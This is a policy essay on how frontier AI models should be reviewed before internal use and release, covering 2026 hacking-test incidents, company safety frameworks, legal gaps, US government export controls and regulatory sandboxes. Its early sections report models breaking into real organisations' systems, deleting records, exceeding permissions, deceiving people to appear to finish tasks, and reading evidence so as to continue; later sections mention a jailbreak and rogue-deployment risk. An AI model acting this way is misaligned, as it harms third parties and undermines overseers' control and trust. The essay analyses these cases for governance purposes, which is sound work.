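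Agents can cause harm without anyone intending it. An internal agent may have permission to read private code, write experimental code, start training runs and call on other AI systems. In early 2026, METR found that agents inside the leading companies could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to verify. They were much weaker at strategy and stealth. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or overstepped their permissions to finish or appear to finish. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios where an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. The evidence so far therefore gives more reason to worry about agents being reckless than about them scheming.

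Finally, when a company's models write much of its code and help design its experiments, a flaw in one model can affect the training or testing of the next. Reviewers might then judge the new model with tests that the old one helped to write. Internal use can also speed up research and so widen the gap between the company's best model and any that outsiders have examined.

None of these routes depends much on the number of users. Suppose a public chatbot has a million users, each of whom can use it only to change their own files, while 50 engineers use an agent with permission to change the software that serves those million people. One bad change by the agent could affect all of them. Reviewers assessing a model's exposure should therefore consider what the model can reach and how easily someone could copy it, as well as how many people have accounts.

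### The test incidents of 2026

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into other organisations' systems. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first three on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, added the fourth and has the fullest analysis.

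All four incidents happened during hacking exercises that the same outside partner had built. In each, the model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target and was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models ran without their usual cyber safeguards, as is standard in such tests.

| Model | What it did | What it made of the evidence that its target was real |
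|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | Broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like the fictional target's, copied user data in bulk and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated accounts | Concluded that it was in a replica of the whole internet, then stopped when it realised its mistake |
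| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then got into a security company's database | Kept stating that everything was simulated, despite strong evidence against this |

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It later concluded that the models had also been reckless and interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue. In one experiment, staff reran Mythos 5 from various points in the incident with clearer signs that the surroundings were real, but this made little difference until the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated exercise based on the incidents, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the exercise.

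Each run involved one copy of a model and no customers, yet outside organisations suffered real break-ins. The tests themselves caused the harm, and they were the kind that a strict review before release would require. Requiring more of them would have meant more runs in the same faulty environment.

The most useful earlier review would have checked the test environment before any model entered it. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended. Testing a network connection is also much easier than testing a model's character. The company now sets requirements that partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

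Reading the logs promptly would also have helped. The Opus 4.6 incident took place in January, but Anthropic found it only in August, while collecting transcripts for METR. If someone had noticed the open connection in January, the company could probably have prevented the other three incidents, which involved later models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

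Stricter alignment testing is less promising. Anthropic's audits before release did not detect misalignment this severe because the company had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and contained signs both that it was simulated and that it was real. Raising the pass mark on the existing tests would not have revealed the problem. Anthropic has added tests of this kind and expects that other gaps remain.

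Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, which gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test. The model then took a series of unauthorised actions. Isolation would not have prevented this, because the institute had granted the access deliberately. When a test needs a live connection, the reviewer has to decide beforehand what the model may do with it and who will stop the run.

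### What companies require of themselves

The leading companies' safety frameworks cover internal use to different degrees. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its April 2025 version, covers significant agents used only internally if they are substantially more capable than earlier systems. A model that reaches the "High" capability level needs safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

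The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls for a safety case review, in which staff examine a written argument that the risk is acceptable, before the external launch of a model that has reached a critical capability level. For the levels that concern AI research, the company also conducts this review before large-scale internal use.

Anthropic relies more on scheduled reports. Under the policy it adopted in February 2026, it publishes a risk report every three to six months that also covers models in internal use. The 24-hour window for Mythos Preview shows that it can also require a review before first use, though a short one. thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August report describes the situation on 15 July. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of that report but had not done so.

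Google DeepMind's approach comes closest to requiring models to pass review before internal use, but only for one type of risk and only at large scale. OpenAI's most clearly requires protection during development, though only at its highest capability level. None of the three approaches lets an outsider stop a company from using its own model.

These rules also depend on the company recognising when a model has crossed a threshold. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed with the company that catastrophic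 risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A requirement that starts at a threshold can therefore start late even if the company is acting in good faith.

### Three gaps in the law

Kwon and Casper examined how far the laws of early 2026 covered internal use and found three gaps. The scope of the rules is unclear, they are written for products that stay the same between reviews, and regulators lack the information to know what to ask for. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

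| Gap | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Probably covers most internal use, but the boundary with research is untested | Covers "extensive" internal use without defining it | The same, for models with some connection to New York |
| Static compliance | New assessment after a material change, as judged by the company | Quarterly summaries, plus the company's own criteria for disclosing changes | The same |
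| Information | Detailed Model Reports only for models on the market | Confidential summaries; incident reports within 15 days; whistleblower protection | Confidential summaries; incident reports within 72 hours; registration of developers, but no whistleblower protection |

Whether the EU AI Act covers internal use depends on two exemptions. One of them, Article 2(6), exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper read this exemption narrowly. On their reading, it covers a model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study it, but not a coding agent that speeds up work on the next commercial model, because the agent's purpose is to help develop a product.

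Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a system is placed on the market or put into service. Since the Act's definition of "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's "own use", Kwon and Casper think this exemption ends when the company starts using the system for real work. It is less clear when the exemption ends for general-purpose models, because the Act refers to placing them on the market but not to putting them into service. But Recital 97 treats a model as being on the market once its provider has built it into a system that is in service, which a company normally does when it connects a model to its internal tools.

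In January this was an argument about untested wording, but the summer's incidents have made it a practical question for the Commission, which was assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies in December. Article 2(8) is probably the companies' better defence, since the models were undergoing tests. However, the same paragraph excludes testing in real-world conditions from the exemption, and whether that covers a test that reached the real world by accident is open to dispute.

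The American laws mention internal use. A large developer in California has to explain how it assesses catastrophic risk from using its own models, including the risk that a model evades oversight. It must also review its assessments when it decides to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". RAISE has nearly identical provisions. Neither law specifies whether "extensively" refers to the number of staff, the hours of use or how much the company relies on the results. Both define deployment as giving a third party access, so the public transparency report is due only when outsiders get access to the model.

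The second gap appears when a model changes gradually. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes daily and connects to new tools throughout February. By March it may be much more capable, though the company judged each change too small to report. One remedy would be to compare each version with the last one assessed rather than with the previous day's. Without such a rule, the quarterly summary is the main safeguard in both states.

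The third gap is that even a regulator with the power to demand documents about a system must first know that the system exists. The public notices a new product and users complain about it, but an internal model produces no such signals. New York's register, which developers must renew every two years, will identify the companies to ask but not the models they are using. In both states, companies send summaries that nobody independent has to check.

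Some legislators want to go further. CSIS's *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework* describes progress on SB 813, a California bill about independent verification organisations, which could help with the lack of checking. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, and Alex Bores, a sponsor of RAISE, joined an Illinois legislator in asking companies for an industry-wide safety pact after the Hugging Face incident. Wiener and Bores seem to think their own laws are not enough.

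### Reviewing a company instead of a model

METR's 2026 assessments show how an outsider can learn about models that nobody plans to sell. In February and March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. They also told METR how they used and monitored AI and how quickly they were progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which confidential details it could publish, and METR wrote a public report about all four.

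METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it highly robust.

METR designed the exercise to recur periodically, whether or not a company is about to release anything. For assessing the risk of misaligned agents, this has a clear advantage over reviewing one model at launch. The model on sale may not be the company's most capable, and the danger from an internal agent depends on its permissions and on who monitors it, which a test of the model alone won't reveal. METR still reviews individual models before release, and its *Updates* list such evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

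METR openly acknowledges that the pilot also had weaknesses. A company could leave silently at any point before it had approved any of its confidential information for the report. METR depends on good relations with the companies, and it sometimes held back an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. But no company had the right to approve the final report.

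METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026, but the assessment it published in November covered only Anthropic and addressed the narrower question of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews.

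METR's best estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. The estimate falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other developers' models, and much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

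If the estimate that progress has doubled in speed is right, a quarterly report now covers as much progress as a half-yearly one used to. A review schedule that seemed frequent enough when legislators wrote it can become too infrequent as progress speeds up.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because it said the evidence could help other developers. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities midway through the assessment. METR was at least able to disclose that evidence had been redacted.

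The terms differ from one review to the next. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's own report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. METR took on that review before Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team was getting access like an employee's. The wider access is an improvement, but a reviewer whose access depends on the company's goodwill is in a weak position to make demands. A law could fix this by giving the reviewer a right to the information and letting someone other than the company decide on redactions.

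### What a strict gate would cost

The best argument against a strict gate is that internal models are unfinished. Further training can remove a fault that a reviewer finds early, and the company may discover the fault only by using the model. Anthropic, for example, corrected Mythos Preview's training after the incidents during internal use. If a gate had kept the model from staff until it behaved well, the company would have had less to learn from.

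Strict review can also slow safety research. Researchers need versions of a model without safeguards to measure what it can do, and they sometimes train models to misbehave so they can study the result. Anthropic learned how Mythos 5 had reasoned by running it again in altered versions of the incident. A rule that banned all internal use of a model after it failed a review would have stopped this work too. But an exemption for anything a company calls safety research would be easy to abuse, since the same experiment can often serve both safety and capabilities. A better rule would allow the research under tighter conditions, with fewer people and no connection to outside systems.

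Governments are not ready to run such a gate either. Without competent staff, it would delay every model or approve them all. The EU's AI Office has few people to evaluate models. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams argue that no US agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and that the only people who examined it did so with OpenAI's consent.

Giving outsiders access creates a security risk. METR disclosed two incidents this year, in which attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed its infrastructure. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but a regulator holding copies of several companies' unreleased models would be a far more attractive target. Reviewers can reduce this risk by working on the company's premises. Kwon and Casper point out that the US nuclear regulator already keeps inspectors on site at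 power plants.

Internal systems change too often for a company to review every version before staff use it. If a company altered its model every day and each version needed a 24-hour review, staff would never be able to use the latest version. Internal use may also have no clear starting date, because a model can move from an experiment to a tool that everyone relies on without anyone deciding that it should.

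### Alternatives to a gate

Notification is the least burdensome alternative. A company could tell the government when it starts using a model above some level of capability, which safeguards the model has, and what the model can access. In 2025, METR advised the US government to prepare for requirements to report training runs and deployments above a certain scale. Notification gives regulators much of the information they lack, because they then know which systems to ask about. A small office could handle notices from a handful of companies. But notification does not prevent someone from stealing a model or an AI agent from acting recklessly.

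The threshold for notifying is harder to choose. Kwon and Casper suggest it could depend on how the system is used, such as whether the company relies on its work or gives it access to sensitive infrastructure. This matches the risk well, but regulators would have to trust the company's description. The alternative is a threshold based on the total computing power a company uses to run the model, which is easier to verify but would catch some harmless systems and miss some dangerous ones. Requiring notice when either threshold is met would leave less room for evasion.

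Periodic review can go deeper, and suits problems that build up slowly, such as growing permissions, poor monitoring or accelerating research. It is too slow for a model that becomes dangerous between visits. Mythos Preview spent six weeks in internal use before Anthropic announced it. An outside team that visited for a day or two every 13 weeks would have a better than even chance of missing those six weeks entirely. Periodic review therefore also needs triggers, like those in the European Code, that bring the next visit forward after a large jump in capability.

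Security requirements are the strongest of the alternatives against theft, because they work before anyone knows exactly what the model can do. A company can protect its weights from the first day of training and isolate its test environments before it has a model to test. The requirements should depend on the model's forecast capabilities, since security added after a dangerous capability appears may be too late. They help less against an agent that causes damage with permissions its owner gave it, and they do not address the pace of research.

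Gates still make sense at the few moments when exposure rises sharply, such as the first time a model can act on company systems, use the internet without restrictions, or start training runs without a person's approval. Each generation of models has few such moments, so even a review of several days would add little time compared with months of training. Between reviews, the company could change the model daily under monitoring. How strict each gate should be depends on how large the possible loss is compared with the benefit.

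Kwon and Casper argue that internal use of a system should trigger the same safety and security requirements as external use of a comparable one. This seems right for security but too simple for safeguards. An internal version that refuses nothing would, by design, fail any test for public release. The reviewer should ask whether the restrictions around it, such as a short list of users and an isolated network, reduce the risk as much as refusals would for the public version.

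A regulator also needs a way to punish a company that ignores these duties, and fines have limited use when violations are so hard to detect. Employees may be the only people who notice, so New York's lack of whistleblower protection is a serious omission. Kwon and Casper also suggest barring a company from releasing models until it can show that it has followed the rules on internal use. This would put pressure on companies that want to sell their models, but not on a company content to keep its best model to itself.

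## What happens when strictness is concentrated just before release

No U.S. federal law requires developers to submit AI models for review at any stage. In 2026, however, the federal government expanded its testing of unreleased models, forced one company to withdraw two models and persuaded another to delay a general release. Its strictest measures all came within a few weeks of a launch, so they are useful evidence of how late review works. The government also kept its rules secret, and some of the problems that followed had more to do with the secrecy than the timing.

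### The American measures of 2026

On 5 May, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office in the US Department of Commerce, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They allow CAISI to test the companies' models before public release and to keep studying them afterwards. Anthropic and OpenAI already had similar agreements. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, reports more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards or none.

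President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to these models and help it choose "trusted partners" to receive them early.

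The government's access lasts for up to 30 days, so three days would comply. Under the order, access ends when the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, which can be well before public release, although news reports often describe the period as the month before public release. The order covers only cyber capabilities, while the European Code always includes four kinds of risk. The order attaches no consequence to a bad result, and it rules out reading the framework as authority for mandatory licensing. Just Security, a law and policy journal, points out that the president could not lawfully have created a licensing system without a statute.

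| Date in 2026 | What happened | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| 5 May | CAISI announces testing agreements with three more developers | Voluntary |
| 2 June | The president orders a review framework | Voluntary for developers |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | Binding |
| 26 June | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners | Government request |
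| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again | Exception to the controls |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls, and Fable 5 returns the next day | End of the controls |
| 8 July | The administration clears GPT-5.6 for a broad launch | Follows from the request |
| 1 August | Officials finish the framework but do not publish it | Voluntary for developers |
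| Early November | The administration declines to release key framework documents | Dispute under freedom-of-information law |

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, and Mythos 5 to a few partners, on Tuesday 9 June. At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, it received a US government directive barring foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the directive gave no details of the security concern and that officials had supplied only verbal evidence.

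The concern was a jailbreak, found by Amazon researchers, that got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit the flaw. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), less capable models such as GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and every model the company tested could produce the same exploit. If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 denied attackers very little. But this account comes from Anthropic, which lost its product for 18 days, and the public has not seen the government's evidence.

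The government was gentler with OpenAI, and two White House offices asked it to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first such request before a launch. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reports that the administration wanted to approve customers case by case. OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, according to Fortune (2026), but it had just seen a competitor lose access to its own product.

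### Was it a licensing system?

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government created a licensing system in all but name. He says no single step amounts to one, but the export controls made later requests very hard to refuse. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches a similar conclusion. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's statement when the controls ended supports them. He wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

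"Licensing" seems a fair description of late June and early July, when two companies were waiting for official permission to sell finished models. Whether the term still applies is less clear. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, lists basic facts that remain unknown, including which models the framework covers and whether developers may still share models with foreign governments. The second question matters because the UK's AI Security Institute was one of the bodies that tested Fable 5's safeguards.

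The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, goes further and argues that companies refusing the supposedly voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. The Fable case is weak evidence for this because Anthropic had not refused. By its own account, it worked with the US government for weeks before launch to test the safeguards. Even so, taking the tests gave it no assurance that it could keep its model on the market. Retaliation for something else is harder to rule out, since the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over whether to label it a "supply chain risk". Conner, who is very critical of the process, accepts that the action itself may have been legitimate.

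### What reviewers gain by waiting

Reviewers who wait until the end can test what people will use. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in its family, METR (2026) had access to the final checkpoint, a version without guardrails, and the model's unedited reasoning. An evaluator can compare the first two to separate what the model can do from what the product will let a customer do. This comparison is impossible halfway through training because the product's safeguards do not exist yet. Anthropic doubled the staff working on Fable 5's cyber safeguards in the month before launch, so an earlier review would have missed much of what protected the public.

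SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* shows what a late test can find. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, tested several checkpoints and reported results for the one it understood to be representative of the launch version. That checkpoint answered 99% of safe biology questions correctly but refused only 66% of high-risk ones, while the best models refuse more than 90%. Results from an early checkpoint would have been much less informative, because post-training can change how often a model refuses.

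A late review also ends in one visible decision. Unlike internal use, a public launch has a clear date and someone has to approve it, so people know who made the decision if it was a bad one.

### How long evaluators get

Outside evaluators often have little time to test a model before release. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists the testing periods that developers and evaluators have disclosed.

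| Model | Released | Evaluator | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

These evaluators did different jobs, so the table does not show that windows are shrinking. All four windows are shorter than the European Code's minimum of 20 business days for most evaluations. METR had one of the longer windows for its work on GPT-5, but it received its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and delivered preliminary results on 1 August, only six days before the launch. If it had found a serious fault, OpenAI would have had less than a week to correct it without delaying the launch.

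Some tests also need long preparation. One evaluator told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that to test responsibly whether a model can exploit serious unpublished flaws, his team would have to buy information about them, at $50,000 to $100,000 per flaw. A test with 30 flaws would cost $1.5 million to $3 million. Nobody can arrange that in eight days, but an evaluator who knew months ahead what the model was likely to do could have the test ready. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, also warns that the order's review period may be too short to identify some risks.

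More testing before launch helps find jailbreaks, but the benefit is limited. Suppose testers find a particular weakness once in every 10,000 hours, on average. If they spend 3,000 hours testing before launch, they have a 26% chance of finding it, and doubling the time raises that to 45%. If 10,000 users each spend an hour looking for jailbreaks on the first day after launch, the chance that at least one finds the weakness is 63%. Fable 5's testers spent thousands of hours on its safeguards, and the government still learned of a jailbreak within three days of the launch. A regulator should therefore expect some jailbreaks after any launch and decide beforehand which ones would be serious enough to justify withdrawing a model.

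Longer windows would also not make reviewers more independent. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published.

### The money is already spent

By the time a late review starts, the developer has paid for the training run. This makes approval more likely, even if everyone reasons correctly.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that training a model costs 60, and that releasing it brings a benefit of 100 if it is safe and a loss of 900 if it is harmful. Once the model exists, the 60 has already been spent, so the reviewer should ignore it. The risk bar, the highest probability of harm at which release is still justified, is 100/(100 + 900), or 10%.

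Before training, the 60 has not yet been spent, so training and releasing the model is worthwhile only if (1 − p) × 100 − p × 900 is more than 60, which means p must be below 4%. If nobody expects to learn more about the risk before release, a model with a 7% chance of being harmful is worth releasing once trained, even though it was not worth training. A government that reviews models only at the end will therefore approve some that it should have stopped at the start.

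People also make the sunk-cost mistake of treating past spending as a reason to continue. A company's managers might count the 60 in favour of release because they don't want to admit they wasted it. Reviewers inside the company work for these managers, and a government reviewer may hesitate to write off a model that cost billions.

The launch date adds to the pressure, because sales staff have made promises and a competitor may be about to release something similar. When OpenAI had to replace its planned open launch of GPT-5.6 with a limited preview, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the change as "bad news". OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) argues that government access of this kind should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, including cyber defenders. Reviewers should take this real harm to users into account. But companies choose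 their own launch dates, so a company that leaves only a week for testing has created much of the urgency itself.

A strict late review can improve decisions made much earlier if companies can predict it. Suppose the company would earn the whole 100, but thinks there is a 50% chance that the reviewer will reject the model. It would then pay 60 for expected earnings of 50, so it would either drop the project or change the plan to improve its chances, perhaps by removing dangerous material from the training data. A company that has no idea what the reviewer will demand can't adjust its plans this way.

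### What a developer can still fix

Anthropic fixed the Fable 5 jailbreak in about two weeks. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, and reports that this blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. When the classifier blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. This kind of repair suits a late review because it doesn't change the main model. SecureBio's finding about refusals might allow a similar repair, since the best systems on its test combine trained refusals with separate filters.

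Faults that come from training are much harder to repair. For example, Anthropic later found recklessness in Mythos 5, and the improvement came in newer models. A filter can stop a model from answering a dangerous question, but it works poorly against bad judgment in an agent that takes hundreds of ordinary-looking steps. A reviewer who finds such a fault just before release has to hold the model back for months of further training, restrict what it may do, or release it and hope that the next one is better.

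It is also easier to keep knowledge out of a model than to remove it after training. Before training, a developer can remove papers on making viruses more dangerous from the data for little more than the cost of the filtering. If the papers stay in and a reviewer finds the resulting ability in the finished model, the developer can train the model to refuse and add classifiers, but the ability is still in the weights. Anyone who steals the weights can try to undo the refusals.

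### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily, but they cannot foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are clear, so much of the economy and daily life depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. His example is an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads. The dust was a real problem that people could already see, but they could not yet predict the much larger consequences of cars.

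A frontier AI model goes through this cycle in months. Before training, a developer can change almost anything about the model but can only forecast its abilities. Once the model is finished, evaluators can measure it directly, but only its outer layers are still easy to change. After release, customers build products on it. By Anthropic's count, Fable 5 had reached hundreds of millions of people when the company had to switch it off three days after launch. Collingridge's argument therefore favours review before release over review afterwards, but it also explains why the last few weeks before release are an awkward time to discover a fault.

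The dilemma is less severe for AI models than for roads or power stations, because developers replace their models often. If reviewers find a fault too late in one model, the developer can still plan the next training run around it, but this helps only if the first mistake is survivable.

Collingridge recommended keeping technologies easy to correct, so that mistakes do less harm. He did not think that better forecasting would solve the problem. The fallback from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 is a small example of his approach, as is any safeguard that a developer can replace without retraining the model. Publishing a model's weights makes mistakes harder to correct, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

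### Lateness, secrecy and discretion

The government finished its framework by the 1 August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that officials would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. They had shown it to selected technology companies, generally leaving out smaller and open-source developers, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). In September, more than 25 organisations from left and right called for its publication. A lawsuit by the nonprofit Protect Democracy then produced 132 pages of records, but officials had blacked out nearly everything of substance, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the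 administration later refused to hand over key documents, despite a September agreement with the nonprofit.

The government has some good reasons for speed and secrecy. The German broadcaster DW reports that officials feared Russia, China or criminals would use the new models to find flaws in American software. Officials hoped that staggering the launch of GPT-5.6 would give intelligence agencies time to identify threats first. A detailed hacking benchmark could also reveal which weaknesses worry the NSA, and developers who knew the questions could train their models to do well or badly on them.

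These reasons justify keeping the test questions secret, but not the rules. Driving examiners can keep the route secret even when everyone knows what counts as a failure. The government could publish which kinds of model it reviews, how long a review takes, who decides, what a company can do after a refusal and how an organisation becomes a trusted partner, all without helping a foreign hacker.

Cato mainly criticizes the lack of these rules. Nobody outside knows what made Fable 5 too dangerous to sell or what later made it safe enough, and a company has no formal way to appeal. Cato opposes drug-style approval for AI but thinks even the FDA's process is better in this respect, because Congress defined it and officials must give reasons.

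The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) focuses more on the quality of the evidence. The NSA's director helps set the standard and also decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The Federation proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. Their staff already work with classified material, and the centres do not depend on AI companies for money. The agencies would still make the final decision. However, adding an assessor would leave less of the 30-day limit for testing unless the work began earlier.

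Clear rules alone would have solved only some of these problems. If the government had published them in May and still reviewed models only at the end, Anthropic would have known whether a narrow jailbreak could lead to a withdrawal. OpenAI could have run comparable tests during training and scheduled its launch around the review. Smaller developers could have read the same rules as large ones. But evaluators would still have had a few weeks at most, and faults from training would still have been expensive to fix. The review would also have done nothing about harm during internal use. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, told Axios that external deployment is "no longer the important barrier for harm".

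If the government had kept its rules secret but moved the review to before training, a refused company would have lost much less money and could have changed its plans cheaply. But officials' discretion would have been more dangerous, because fewer people would have noticed how they used it. Fable 5's users knew within hours that it was gone. When an official quietly blocks a training run, there are no users to complain, so a government could favour one company over another with little risk of discovery. Earlier review therefore makes published rules and a right of appeal more important.

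Poor coordination was a separate fault. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which imposed the export controls. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department took a model off the market even though its own testers thought highly of the safeguards. A rule about whose judgment counts could have prevented this at any stage of development.

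A shared scale for jailbreaks would also have helped. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how much work an attacker has to add, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion if weaker models can do the same. Companies have an interest in a lenient scale, so the government should not simply adopt theirs. It could publish its own thresholds for the same four criteria.

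Officials will still sometimes need to act within hours, before they can fully explain why. Conner proposes that Congress give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure and court review. Anthropic also wants a statute that lets the government block unsafe releases, and Cato, which dislikes preapproval, asks Congress to set limits. Such a law could make an emergency order expire after, say, ten days, which is shorter than the 18 days the controls on Fable 5 lasted. The order could continue only if the government gave the company its reasons in writing and a judge, who can examine classified evidence in private, agreed to extend it.

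## How regulatory sandboxes relax rules in exchange for supervision

A company that tests an unfinished product in a regulatory sandbox accepts supervision, and in return the regulator relaxes something, such as the threat of fines, the need for a licence, or a rule that the product would break. In an early example, the Philippine central bank let two telecoms companies try out mobile money in 2004, before any rules for it existed, and issued formal guidelines five years later. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened the best-known sandbox, for financial technology, in 2016.

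A sandbox can make review stricter or more lenient overall, depending on which duties the regulator gives up and how much supervision it adds.

### The exchange, step by step

The EU AI Act requires member states to set up sandboxes and describes how they work in Articles 57 and 58. Suppose a small company has built software that marks school essays, a use the Act classes as high-risk.

1. **Application.** The company applies to the national authority. Under the European Commission's *Article 58*, it should get an answer within three months, and small companies don't pay except for unusual costs.
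2. **Plan.** The two sides agree in writing on aims, methods, conditions and a timetable. Here, the software will mark the work of 600 pupils in 12 schools for one term.
3. **Limits.** The authority sets a period that suits the project and can extend it. A test on real people also needs specific safeguards, so the teachers will mark every essay too and only their marks will count.
4. **Supervision.** Officials explain what the law requires, look for risks and check whether the company's fixes work. If the software marks down pupils who are writing in a second language and the company can't correct this, the officials can suspend the test or end it.
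5. **Exit report.** The authority writes up the test and its results. The company can also ask for written proof of what it completed successfully.

Much of this can happen without involving any pupils. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, emphasizes working through new and complex legal questions before a product goes on sale.

### Relief from fines, but not from liability

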